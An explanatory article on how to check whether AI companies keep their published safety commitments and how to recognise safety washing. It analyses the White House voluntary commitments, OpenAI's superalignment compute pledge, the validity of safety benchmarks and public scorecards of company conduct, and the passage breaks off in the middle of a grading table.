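# Checking whether AI companies keep their safety promises, and how to recognise safety washing

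## Promises, conduct and the meaning of safety washing

Safety washing means presenting a company or product as safer or more responsible than its conduct supports. Critics mostly accuse artificial intelligence (AI) companies of it, because those companies make so many commitments about safety. A commitment is a company's public statement that it will or will not do something specific. AI companies publish ethical principles, sign pledges at the request of governments and write rulebooks for testing their most capable models. Outsiders can see these documents and the finished product, but most of the evidence of whether a company keeps to the documents is in training runs, internal test results and release meetings that outsiders cannot see.

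There are more of these documents every year. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, found that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025. Over the same period, the yearly count in the AI Incident Database, a public repository of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, rose from 233 to 362. This doesn't prove bad faith, because the two figures cover different sets of organisations and wider use of AI brings more incidents however careful companies are. But an increase in policies is not, on its own, evidence of better conduct.

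### Four kinds of promise

Broad principles are the loosest kind of promise. A well-known example is Google's AI Principles, which the company has described as an ethical charter for its research and products. Nobody can directly check whether a company upholds a value such as fairness. Outsiders can at most ask what body or procedure the company set up to apply it, and whether that body or procedure had any power.

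Pledges to governments are more specific. The White House's 2023 *Voluntary AI Commitments* contain eight undertakings by companies that build generative models. Anyone can check some of these, such as the promises to run a bounty scheme for people who report unsafe behaviour and to publish reports with major new models. The companies also undertook to limit access to unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) to staff whose jobs require it, but only people inside a company, or outsiders it lets in, can confirm that it does.

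A safety framework is a company's published rules for how it will test its most capable models and what it will do when they reach set danger thresholds. An early example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose first version, from September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to rising levels of dangerous capability. Any reader can compare a framework with the company's published test reports, but a reviewer needs inside access to check whether staff ran the tests as written, on the final model, and before the decision to release it.

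A company does not choose its legal duties, but it makes a promise of sorts when it claims to comply with them. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Stanford HAI illustrates oversight with a hiring tool, for which a person must review every adverse decision and rejected candidates need a clear way to ask for reconsideration. Regulators and courts check whether companies meet their legal duties and, unlike journalists and academics, can compel them to hand over documents.

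### From greenwashing to safety washing

The biologist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake while saving on laundry bills. Researchers still disagree about the exact definition (Koch and Denner, 2025), but they broadly agree that it means a discrepancy between "green talk and green walk".

The idea reached technology policy around 2018. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) wrote of "ethics-washing", crediting a talk Chris Marsden had given in Cambridge that May. He complained that companies and governments were treating ethics as a soft substitute for law. His example is a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved and, in the same session, blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data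 without a legal basis. Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for distinguishing serious ("thick") commitments from thin ones, including early engagement with the people affected, independent outside oversight, and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment and the law conflict. He thought neither DeepMind nor the European Commission's planned AI ethics guidelines met many of them.

In March 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council to help it apply its AI Principles, then dissolved it nine days later. Critics cite this episode more often than any other. One of the eight members had quit within days, and thousands of employees had called for the removal of another, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to the Times Republican's *Real or artificial?* (2019). The council would have had little power anyway, because it was to meet only four times a year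 and Google's engineers were free to ignore its advice.

Critics can become lazy about accusing companies of safety washing. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) describes the opposite error to ethics washing, in which critics come to dismiss all ethical reasoning in technology as a façade and so lose a useful way of judging policy. Likewise, someone who assumes that every safety document is public relations will not find out which ones change anything.

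Researchers from the MIT Media Lab used the term "machinewashing" in the *Boston Globe* in 2019 for public-relations campaigns that create an appearance of ethical change nobody can verify. Business-ethics scholars have since widened it to include misleading omissions, symbolic gestures and lobbying against stricter rules. *AI Washing* (2026), from the International Trademark Association (INTA), however, uses "AI washing" for a different practice, in which companies overstate how much AI their products contain.

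Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the term "safetywashing" for people presenting themselves or their projects as more helpful to AI safety than they are. His example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in California. Chevron reportedly spends little on the preserve and many millions on advertisements that feature it. Scholl confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist but was less sure of the amounts spent. He also noted that greenwashing often does some real good. Hotel signs that ask guests to save water, for example, probably do save some, and some of the people who put them up care about it. A real benefit behind a safety claim therefore does not rule out safety washing, because the claim may still be far larger than the benefit.

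By November 2023, governments also faced the charge of safety washing. *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, objected to the legitimacy that world leaders had given the summit at Bletchley Park in England. Researchers also use the term in a narrower, technical sense. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many benchmarks presented as measures of safety largely track a model's general capability, which lets a developer pass off general capability gains as safety progress.

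Writers on these terms disagree about whether washing requires a motive, such as getting good press or holding off legislation. Some say it does, while others ask only whether a company's behaviour matches what it signals. The definition at the head of this section follows the second approach, which is more practical for anybody who has to reach a finding because motives are hard to observe from outside. Under this definition, the fault lies in what a company claims, so a company that behaves recklessly but makes no safety claims is not washing. A company whose safeguard fails starts washing if it continues to advertise the safeguard as sound.

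### Two kinds of gap

Organisational sociologists call the gap between an organisation's formal policies and its actual practice decoupling. The classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), argues that organisations adopt many offices, policies and programmes because society expects them, and gain legitimacy from having them whether or not they work. These structures often get in the way of daily work, and enforcing them strictly would disrupt that work and put every inconsistency on record. Organisations therefore let policy and practice drift apart, keep their goals vague (hospitals "treat, not cure" patients) and make inspection ceremonial. Outside bodies such as accrediting agencies, boards and government departments often accept credentials at face value because real inspection is troublesome for them too.

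This first form is policy–practice decoupling, in which a policy exists but nobody follows it. For example, an AI company's framework might require a separate team to approve each new model, but managers facing deadlines release models without that approval. The DeepMind panel that Wagner described is a real case of the same general type, in which claims of ethical conduct coexisted with an unlawful transfer of patient data.

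Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in 2012, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, that this familiar picture leaves out a more common and more consequential gap, between means and ends. Staff follow the policy, but it doesn't achieve its purpose. This problem is common where nobody can see clearly which activities produce which results, which fairly describes AI safety. A company might require every model to pass a standard safety benchmark before release, and keep to that rule. If the benchmark is one of those that Ren and colleagues criticised, scores will rise as models become more capable, whether or not the danger falls. Or the benchmark may test the wrong conditions. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on the AILuminate safety benchmark in normal use, but that every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts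 written to get round a model's safeguards.

An audit that checks only whether a company followed its rules will catch a release that lacked the required sign-off, but it will miss a useless benchmark that was run as required. Bromley and Powell add that organisations whose practices follow the rules but don't serve their goals tend to become more complex internally, constantly reform themselves and divert resources from their core goals. A large, busy safety bureaucracy is therefore weak evidence either way about whether a company's safety work is effective.

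### What resembles washing

Decoupling describes a gap between policy and practice, which can have innocent causes. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units worked out their own responses without central coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Meyer and Rowan went further and called the good faith that ceremony generates "in no way fraudulent", because people who believe in the official structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things work.

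Honest failure is the most common innocent explanation for a broken promise. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012), a study of American nonprofit organisations, separates a lack of will from a lack of capacity, and capacity is plainly short in AI. In Stanford HAI's figures, 59% of businesses named gaps in knowledge as an obstacle to responsible-AI work and 48% named budgets. Whether a company corrected its public claim and spent money on the repair after discovering a failure is better evidence of which it lacked, will or capacity, than the failure itself.

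Some promises are too ambiguous for anyone to establish whether they have been broken. Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" of the company concerned, and "overall more powerful" has no agreed measure. The word "safety" is also ambiguous. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it now covers milder harms and new kinds of harm, compared with its meaning in safety engineering. A company may therefore keep its promise in one sense of the word while its critics judge it by another. Vagueness can also be deliberate. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examine how leading AI companies use public documents about safety to establish their own authority and legitimacy. Still, without evidence that a company exploited the ambiguity to mislead,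 the right finding is that the promise is ambiguous.

Secrecy is harder to judge. A full account of how a model helps with biological weapons could itself assist an attacker, and the White House text allows for this by having companies publish their dangerous-capability evaluations only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". But the company decides what is responsible. Good reasons for keeping results from the public seldom justify keeping them from a vetted auditor or a government institute, so a company that shares them in confidence has a much better case than one that shows them to nobody.

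A company may also change its mind openly. Google said publicly that its council "can't function as we wanted" and closed it. People can fairly object to that decision, or argue that the council was for show from the start, but the closure deceived no one. Keeping the council on the website after it had stopped meeting would have been deceptive. So is replacing the text of a published framework without keeping the old version available or announcing the change.

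The remaining case is a practice that is still being developed. The White House pledge on watermarking, which means embedding a signal that identifies content as AI-generated, applies only to systems that a company introduces after it has developed the watermark. Until then, the company only has to work on developing it. This is reasonable in the first year but less so by the fourth. Meyer and Rowan list promising reform among the ways organisations cope with a structure that does not work, and a promise with no date, budget or named person behind it deserves little credit.

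### Ranking the evidence

The evidence for telling these cases apart varies in how far the company controls it. Disclosure evidence is what a company says about its own conduct. Conduct evidence is any trace of what the company did that does not depend on its own account, such as test results, logs, internal records and spending. Financial auditors have used a similar distinction for decades. Under *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from internal company sources alone. *Auditing Standard No. 15*, the same standard under an earlier number, also treats evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than second-hand evidence, and gives a company's internal information more weight when its controls over that information work.

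Carried over to AI companies, the same reasoning gives a rough ladder, with the evidence a company controls most at the bottom:

1. Press statements, principles and executives' speeches. The company picks the subject, the wording and the moment.
2. Reports and questionnaire answers in a format that somebody else set. The company still writes every answer, but a blank is now visible.
3. Old versions of company documents in outside archives. The company wrote them and can no longer withdraw them.
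4. Outside tests that the company knows about and helps to arrange. It can prepare, and it may choose which version of the model the testers receive.
5. Original internal records that an auditor selects. The company grants access, but does not pick the sample.
6. Material the company did not choose to release, such as employees' disclosures, incident reports and court exhibits.
7. Unannounced tests, in which an outsider uses the product or a reporting channel as an ordinary user would and records what happens.

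The order of the upper rungs is debatable. A departing employee may have a grievance, and a single unannounced test may catch a system when it is performing unusually badly. Disclosure evidence is also useful, because nobody can test a promise without first reading it, and a company's admission against its own interest is valuable evidence even in a press release.

Evidence that ranks high for reliability can also be irrelevant, and the audit standard treats the two separately. An unannounced test of a chatbot can show whether it will help a stranger with a dangerous request, but not how many employees can copy the model's weights. For that, an hour reviewing the access logs is more useful than any number of outside tests.

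## Turning a promise into criteria that can be checked

The evidence worth collecting depends on exactly what the company promised, so a checker has to start from the wording. Save the whole page, with its date and address, and put a copy in a public archive that the company can't edit. An excerpt is not enough, because the promise in the opening lines sometimes differs from the one further down. Then note what the wording settles on each of seven points:

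1. Whom it binds: a parent company, a subsidiary, every signatory.
2. Which models or systems it covers.
3. What act the company promises. "We will test" describes an act, while "we will work toward testing" describes only an effort.
4. The threshold, meaning how much of the act, or how good a result, is enough.
5. The deadline.
6. The exceptions.
7. What evidence would show that the company kept the promise, and what would show that it broke it.

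Most promises leave some of these points open. A checker should record each gap rather than fill it with what the company probably meant, since any verdict that depends on the gap will rest on the checker's own reading. It is also safer to settle the seventh point before looking at the company's conduct, because people who write criteria afterwards tend to fit them to the evidence they found.

### The White House commitments

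The White House commitments exist in two versions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the July 2023 version, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed a version with different wording that September. The first commitment in both versions is about red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The two wordings of that commitment compare as follows.

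| Point | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Seven companies | Eight more companies |
| Models covered | Those more powerful overall than the industry frontier | Those more powerful overall than the company's own best model |
| Act | Internal and external red-teaming | The same |
| Threshold | "Significant attention" to five areas of risk | The same, but only where relevant to the model's capabilities and use |
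| Deadline | No date; applies to each major public release | The same |
| Exceptions | None | A reference to privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations |
| Evidence | Company publishes its red-teaming procedures | The same |

The second row makes the most difference. In effect, the July clause covered only models more powerful than any on the market, while the September clause covered any model more powerful than its developer's previous best. Suppose a single number could measure a model's power, and the best model on the market scores 100. If a company whose best model scores 60 releases one that scores 75, only the September wording covers it. If the company with the top model releases a cheaper one that scores 95, neither wording covers it, however many people use it. The September wording also gives no baseline for a company with no earlier model, and some of the later signatories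 hardly develop models at all.

"Current" is also ambiguous in the July clause. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine read the clause as covering only the next generation of models (*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). If "current" means as of July 2023, the clause covers every later model that beats GPT-4, which is now a great many. If it means as of each model's release, the clause covers only models that beat all their rivals on the day they come out. The September text doesn't specify whether it replaces the July one for the first seven signatories.

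These details can decide whether an accusation is justified. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which is one of the five listed areas. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, a possible precursor. Both companies had signed in July, so they could not use the words "where relevant" as a defence. But the accusation holds only if the models were ahead of the industry frontier on release, which Transformer did not address.

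Other commitments leave the third point, the act itself, unclear. Under the seventh, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The phrase specifies no threshold, deadline or evidence, and "empowering" could mean a bigger budget, a seat in release meetings or a veto. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to define it before they could score it in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on the original wording. For this commitment, they required that a company identify such a team and that its documents indicate the team has either adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

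That is a sensible attempt, but most of the difficulty remains. "Adequate" requires the same judgement as "empowering", a well-funded team that managers always overrule would pass, and the evidence is the company's own description. The two scorers, working separately, disagreed on about a quarter of their first judgements, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to ambiguous wording. They also refined their criteria as they scored, which is hard to avoid with text this loose. An outsider could test a narrower version, which would require that a named team can stop a release and that the company records every objection the team makes and what happened next.

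### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A number does not necessarily make a promise checkable. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over four years, so the deadline falls in July 2027. Compute is processing power, mostly on specialised chips.

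OpenAI did not say what total the 20% would be taken from, and it published no schedule or rule for what would count towards it. It was also unclear who would receive the compute. The announcement's opening lines introduce the team and then tie the compute to "this effort", but a later passage assigns it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", to which many teams were expected to contribute. On either reading, the compute was for work on future, superhuman systems, because OpenAI described its safety work on products such as ChatGPT as separate.

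In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team, days after both its leaders had left. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. They said the team got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budgets and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or a percent or two at first with most of it in the fourth.

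Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment, but two people spoke under their own names. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

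In a letter from Senator Schatz's office (2024), five senators then asked OpenAI whether it would keep its promise to put "20 percent of its computing resources" into AI safety research and, if not, what the real share was. Their paraphrase broadened the promise from 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 to 20 percent of all its compute, and from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general.

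OpenAI replied to US lawmakers that it would keep its promise to give 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). In a post that NDTV reproduced, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had committed the compute to "safety efforts across the entire company", "as we said last july". The 2023 announcement does not support this, because it allowed many teams to use the compute but only for work on superintelligence alignment.

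An example with invented totals shows how much the missing details matter. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 million chip-hours by July 2023, used 100 million in the following year, and doubled its use every year after that.

| Reading of the pledge | Due in year 1 | Due in year 4 | Due over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 total, in equal parts | 5 million | 5 million | 20 million |
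| 20% of the July 2023 total, mostly at the end | 1 million | 17 million | 20 million |
| 20% of all compute used each year | 20 million | 160 million | 300 million |

The running share in the last row is fifteen times the fixed amount. By the fourth year, the equal instalments would be only 0.6% of the company's compute. A team that received 3 million chip-hours in the first year would be well ahead of the late schedule, but would have received 60% of its equal instalment and 15% of its running share.

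The same arithmetic weakens part of Fortune's case. If OpenAI had planned to deliver a fixed total in equal instalments, the team would have been due only a little over 4% of the secured compute by May 2024, so not getting near 20% does not by itself prove a breach. The refused requests are stronger evidence, because a company that planned to deliver later could have told the team when. If the pledge was to the team, and Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI broke it by closing the team three years early. The deadline has not yet passed if the pledge covered superintelligence alignment work across the company, but nobody outside can check progress without the accounts.

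Even if OpenAI opened its accounts, checking the pledge would require a rule for what counts towards it. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 to monitor its riskiest work. The system uses extra compute equal to about 20% of what the monitored work uses. Nothing connects that figure to the 2023 pledge, but OpenAI could count all of the monitoring as "safety efforts" under Altman's wording, whereas under the original wording it would have to show that the monitoring helped to solve superintelligence alignment.

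### Meeting a criterion without improving safety

Some promises are easy to check and still achieve little. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that the nonprofit foundation controlling it would, within a year, add one director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, more than six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard, accepts that this met the requirement but objects that nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. Meeting this clear criterion does not show whether one extra director makes the nonprofit independent.

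The bounty schemes that companies promised the White House have the same weakness. Transformer found that Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their schemes, although jailbreaks are among the faults outsiders are most likely to find. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who assesses AI companies, told the outlet that even a bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies".

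Researchers who design psychological tests call this a problem of validity. A test has construct validity if its scores track the quality it is supposed to measure, which is called the construct. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies the idea to AI and argues that "safety" is too broad to be one construct, but that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests might be one. Validity differs from reliability, which is the consistency of a test's scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of what it is meant to cover.

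Safety benchmarks are especially exposed to this because they are two steps removed from the danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which researchers turn an idea such as harm into a set of prompts and then turn the answers into a number. Of the roughly 210 benchmarks it reviews, 38% explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. About 68% test a model with isolated single exchanges, which is not how people use AI where safety is critical.

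### Does a safety score measure safety or capability?

To find out which safety benchmarks mostly track general capability, Ren and colleagues compared 26 chat models available in 2024, such as Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, in four steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on twelve capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled every benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which gave a table *B* with one row per model.
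2. They ran principal component analysis on the table. This technique finds the weighted mix of scores along which the models differ most. If *PC₁* is the list of weights, model *i*'s capability score is the *i*-th entry of *B · PC₁*. This single mix captured 70.8% of the variation between the models.
3. They scored the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.
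4. They computed the Spearman correlation between the two scores, which compares rankings. It is 100% if the safety ranking matches the capability ranking exactly, around 0 if the two are unrelated, and −100% if one reverses the other.

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to tell apart from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low, and their results varied widely.

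| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
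| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks examined in one study largely tracked capability. Whether a benchmark did so could depend on the choice of formula alone. For example, calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated with plain accuracy at 95.5%, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, correlated at 20.1%.

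BBQ, a test of social bias, is the most useful case for anyone checking a company. Half of its questions are ambiguous, and a model's answers to those can reveal social bias. The other half, which the test's designers included as a comparison, give enough information to settle the answer. Scores on that second half had a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported them as a measure of safety.

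A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. If more capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, users benefit. But the company can't present the gain as the result of separate safety work unless its model beats others of similar capability. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

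Later research supports the general worry but complicates the method. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the proportion of unsafe records. In R-Judge, *p* is 52.7%, so the program scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models with valid results.

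The same experiments showed that a correlation can depend heavily on the choice of models. R-Judge's measure of how often a model correctly clears harmless records correlated with general knowledge at 0.85 on the first nine models, but at 0.16 on twenty. The 2024 percentages are therefore best read as describing the models tested at the time, and a critic who wants to use them against a company today should first rerun the test on current models.

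*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same capability ranked models consistently, while those labelled with the same safety concept often did not. The paper does not treat this as proof of bad design, since a concept such as bias may have many dimensions. But a company that reports one favourable safety score may have had several less favourable ones to choose from. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) criticises this line of work, including that of Ren and colleagues, for treating each benchmark as a black box and not working out which of its parts cause the disagreement. An auditor who finds a suspicious correlation therefore has a reason to examine the benchmark's questions and scoring rule.

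### A checklist for a verifiable promise

With the invented totals from above, a checkable version of OpenAI's pledge might read: "Between July 2023 and June 2027 we will spend at least 20 million chip-hours, which is 20% of the 100 million we have secured, on research into controlling superhuman AI. We will spend at least 4 million in each year, and an outside accountant will publish the figure every August." Few real promises come close to this, but a checker can hold any of them against the following list:

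- The promise names the company it binds, and an outsider could tell on release day whether a given model is covered.
- The verb describes an act that leaves a trace, such as a report, a payment or a log entry.
- Every percentage comes with its total, its unit and a rule for what counts.
- There is a deadline, with earlier milestones if it is more than a year away.
- The exceptions are written down, and the company records each use of them.
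- The company has committed to publishing evidence by a set date. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest a report six months after signing that lists the actions taken on each commitment.
- If the evidence has to stay secret, a named outsider will see it.
- If success depends on a benchmark, the company publishes the scoring rule, the correlation with capability, and the score that a trivial strategy such as refusing everything would get.
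- Meeting the criterion would plausibly reduce the danger that the promise is about.
- The checker can describe realistic conduct that would break the promise.

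## Scoring companies from the public record

Once a checker has turned a promise into yes-or-no questions, the easiest way to answer them is to read what the company has published. Scorecards do this for many companies at once. They need no cooperation from the companies, and anyone can repeat the work or dispute a score. But they rely mostly on disclosure evidence, which is at the bottom of the ladder described earlier, so a high score often means only that a company says it keeps its promises.

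### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues produced the most thorough scorecard for a single set of promises. They used their 30 indicators for the White House commitments, discussed in the previous section, to score the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. This took 480 judgements, one for each indicator at each of the 16 companies.

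They gathered blog posts, technical reports, product policies and similar documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and used the AI search service Perplexity to look for anything they had missed. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside research because they thought it fairer for each company to control its own score. Two of them scored all 480 pairs separately, giving a source and a quotation for each mark, and the whole team discussed every disagreement until it agreed on a score. A company got 1 if its documents showed that it had met the indicator, and 0 if they did not or if there were no documents.

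OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Apple scored lowest, with four (13%), but it had had only five months since signing, while the others had had at least fifteen. The average score was about 52%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 42.5%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 39%.

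Differences between the commitments were even larger. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, 34% on rewarding outsiders who report faults, and 17% on protecting model weights. All 16 published their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers. The scorers gave none of them credit for helping citizens understand the technology. On information-sharing, every company got a point for joining a forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. But only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

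### How far to trust the scores

The two scorers gave the same first answer in 363 of the 480 cases (75.6%). Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", but the scorers would have agreed on about half of the cases if each had passed 52% of the indicators at random. Both would have passed the same indicator 27% of the time (0.52 × 0.52) and failed the same one 23% of the time (0.48 × 0.48).

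Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how far the scorers got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement, so 0 means no better than luck and 1 means that they never disagreed:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.756 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 0.51 is "moderate" on the widely used scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, and "substantial" starts at 0.61. The calculation assumes that both scorers passed 52% of the indicators, roughly the final pass rate. Their separate rates may have differed, but this would change the result very little. For example, rates of 44% and 60% would give a kappa of 0.52.

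The scorers disagreed 117 times, or about seven times per company. They resolved each disagreement through discussion, but another team might well have settled on different answers. A lead of one or two points therefore means very little, but no plausible amount of disagreement between scorers would close the 21-point gap between OpenAI and Apple.

Clerical errors can also distort small leads. The paper's text puts Anthropic and Microsoft level with OpenAI at 83%, but its indicator tables show 24 passes for Anthropic (80%) and 22 for Microsoft (73%). The tables are probably right, because the paper's 74% average for Frontier Model Forum members matches them and not the text. It is therefore safer to add up the individual marks before quoting a company's score.

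Some of the scores also don't match what the companies promised. The companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report faults, *or* to include AI systems in their existing bounty schemes. The study scored these as two separate indicators, worth a point each. Adobe, Amazon and Meta got only one of the two points for including AI systems in existing schemes, although that was enough to keep the promise. Eight of the 16 companies got at least one point, so counting either option as enough would give a pass rate of 50% instead of 34%.

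A point also doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. Meta got two of its 20 points for a climate research partnership and a free course on deep learning, and the evidence for both is Meta's own posts from 2022, a year before it signed the pledge. A company could also score zero without breaching a commitment. The study scored every company's flagship model, but the commitments covered only models above a certain level of power, and some flagships may have been below it.

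### Points for promises that do not apply

The 92% score for watermarking is mostly due to vacuous compliance, which means meeting a criterion only because it does not apply to the company. The promise covers audio and images. Anthropic, Nvidia and Palantir had no flagship models that generated either, so Wang and colleagues gave each of them all four points by default. The seven companies they counted as making such models averaged 83.9%, which is the better figure to quote and is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

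The same practice explains why the paper's data support two different averages, 17% and 22.9%, for protecting model weights, the commitment with the worst result. The commitment has three indicators, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points between them. The abstract and introduction give 17%, with Palantir among eleven companies on zero and the other five sharing eight points. Palantir's own table gives it all three points by default, because the scorers did not believe that it developed frontier models. That raises the total to 11 points out of 48, or 22.9%.

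The company scores work out to 22.9%, but that figure includes Palantir's points, which reflect no security work. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 points out of 45, or 18%, which is more informative.

Default points can distort a single company's score much more than an average. Palantir's table shows 14 passes out of 30, or 47%, but seven of these came by default, four for watermarking and three for model weights. Palantir passed seven of the 23 questions that applied to it, or 30%. Scorers can avoid this problem by marking the other questions "not applicable" and leaving them out of both the passes and the total.

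### Why Meta got the point for protecting children

The seventh White House commitment includes "protecting children". Wang and colleagues gave Meta this point for its partnerships with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that work against child sexual abuse. They did so although, as they note, end-to-end encryption on Meta's platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. (With this kind of encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message.)

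The White House text does not define what protecting children requires, so the scorers adopted a minimum standard. They credited any constructive step, even if the company was also doing things that worked against child protection. This treats all companies alike and avoids some difficult judgements. Encryption, for instance, may work against child protection, but it also protects privacy, which companies are meant to advance under the same sentence of the commitments.

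But a scorecard with this rule cannot detect safety washing, because it does not measure the gap between a company's claims and its conduct. A company that funds a child-safety charity gets the same mark whether its products are harmless or dangerous to children. Wang and colleagues themselves doubt whether commitments this vague mean anything.

The scorers were stricter about companies' claims to have kept their promises. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the scorers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond publication. Meta had also announced plans to introduce insider-threat detection (checks for staff who might steal or leak model weights). It got no point for this because announcing a plan doesn't show that the checks exist.

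### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of adding up yes-or-no marks. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published the Index since 2024. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, grouped into six domains.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Besides company documents, they used benchmark results, news reports and other organisations' research. They also sent each company a 35-question survey on topics that companies rarely write about, such as whistleblower protection and the independence of outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, and the other four did not.

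Seven reviewers, mostly academics, then read the evidence for the domains they knew about and gave each company a letter grade in each one. The institute did not tell them how much weight to give each indicator. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
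|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
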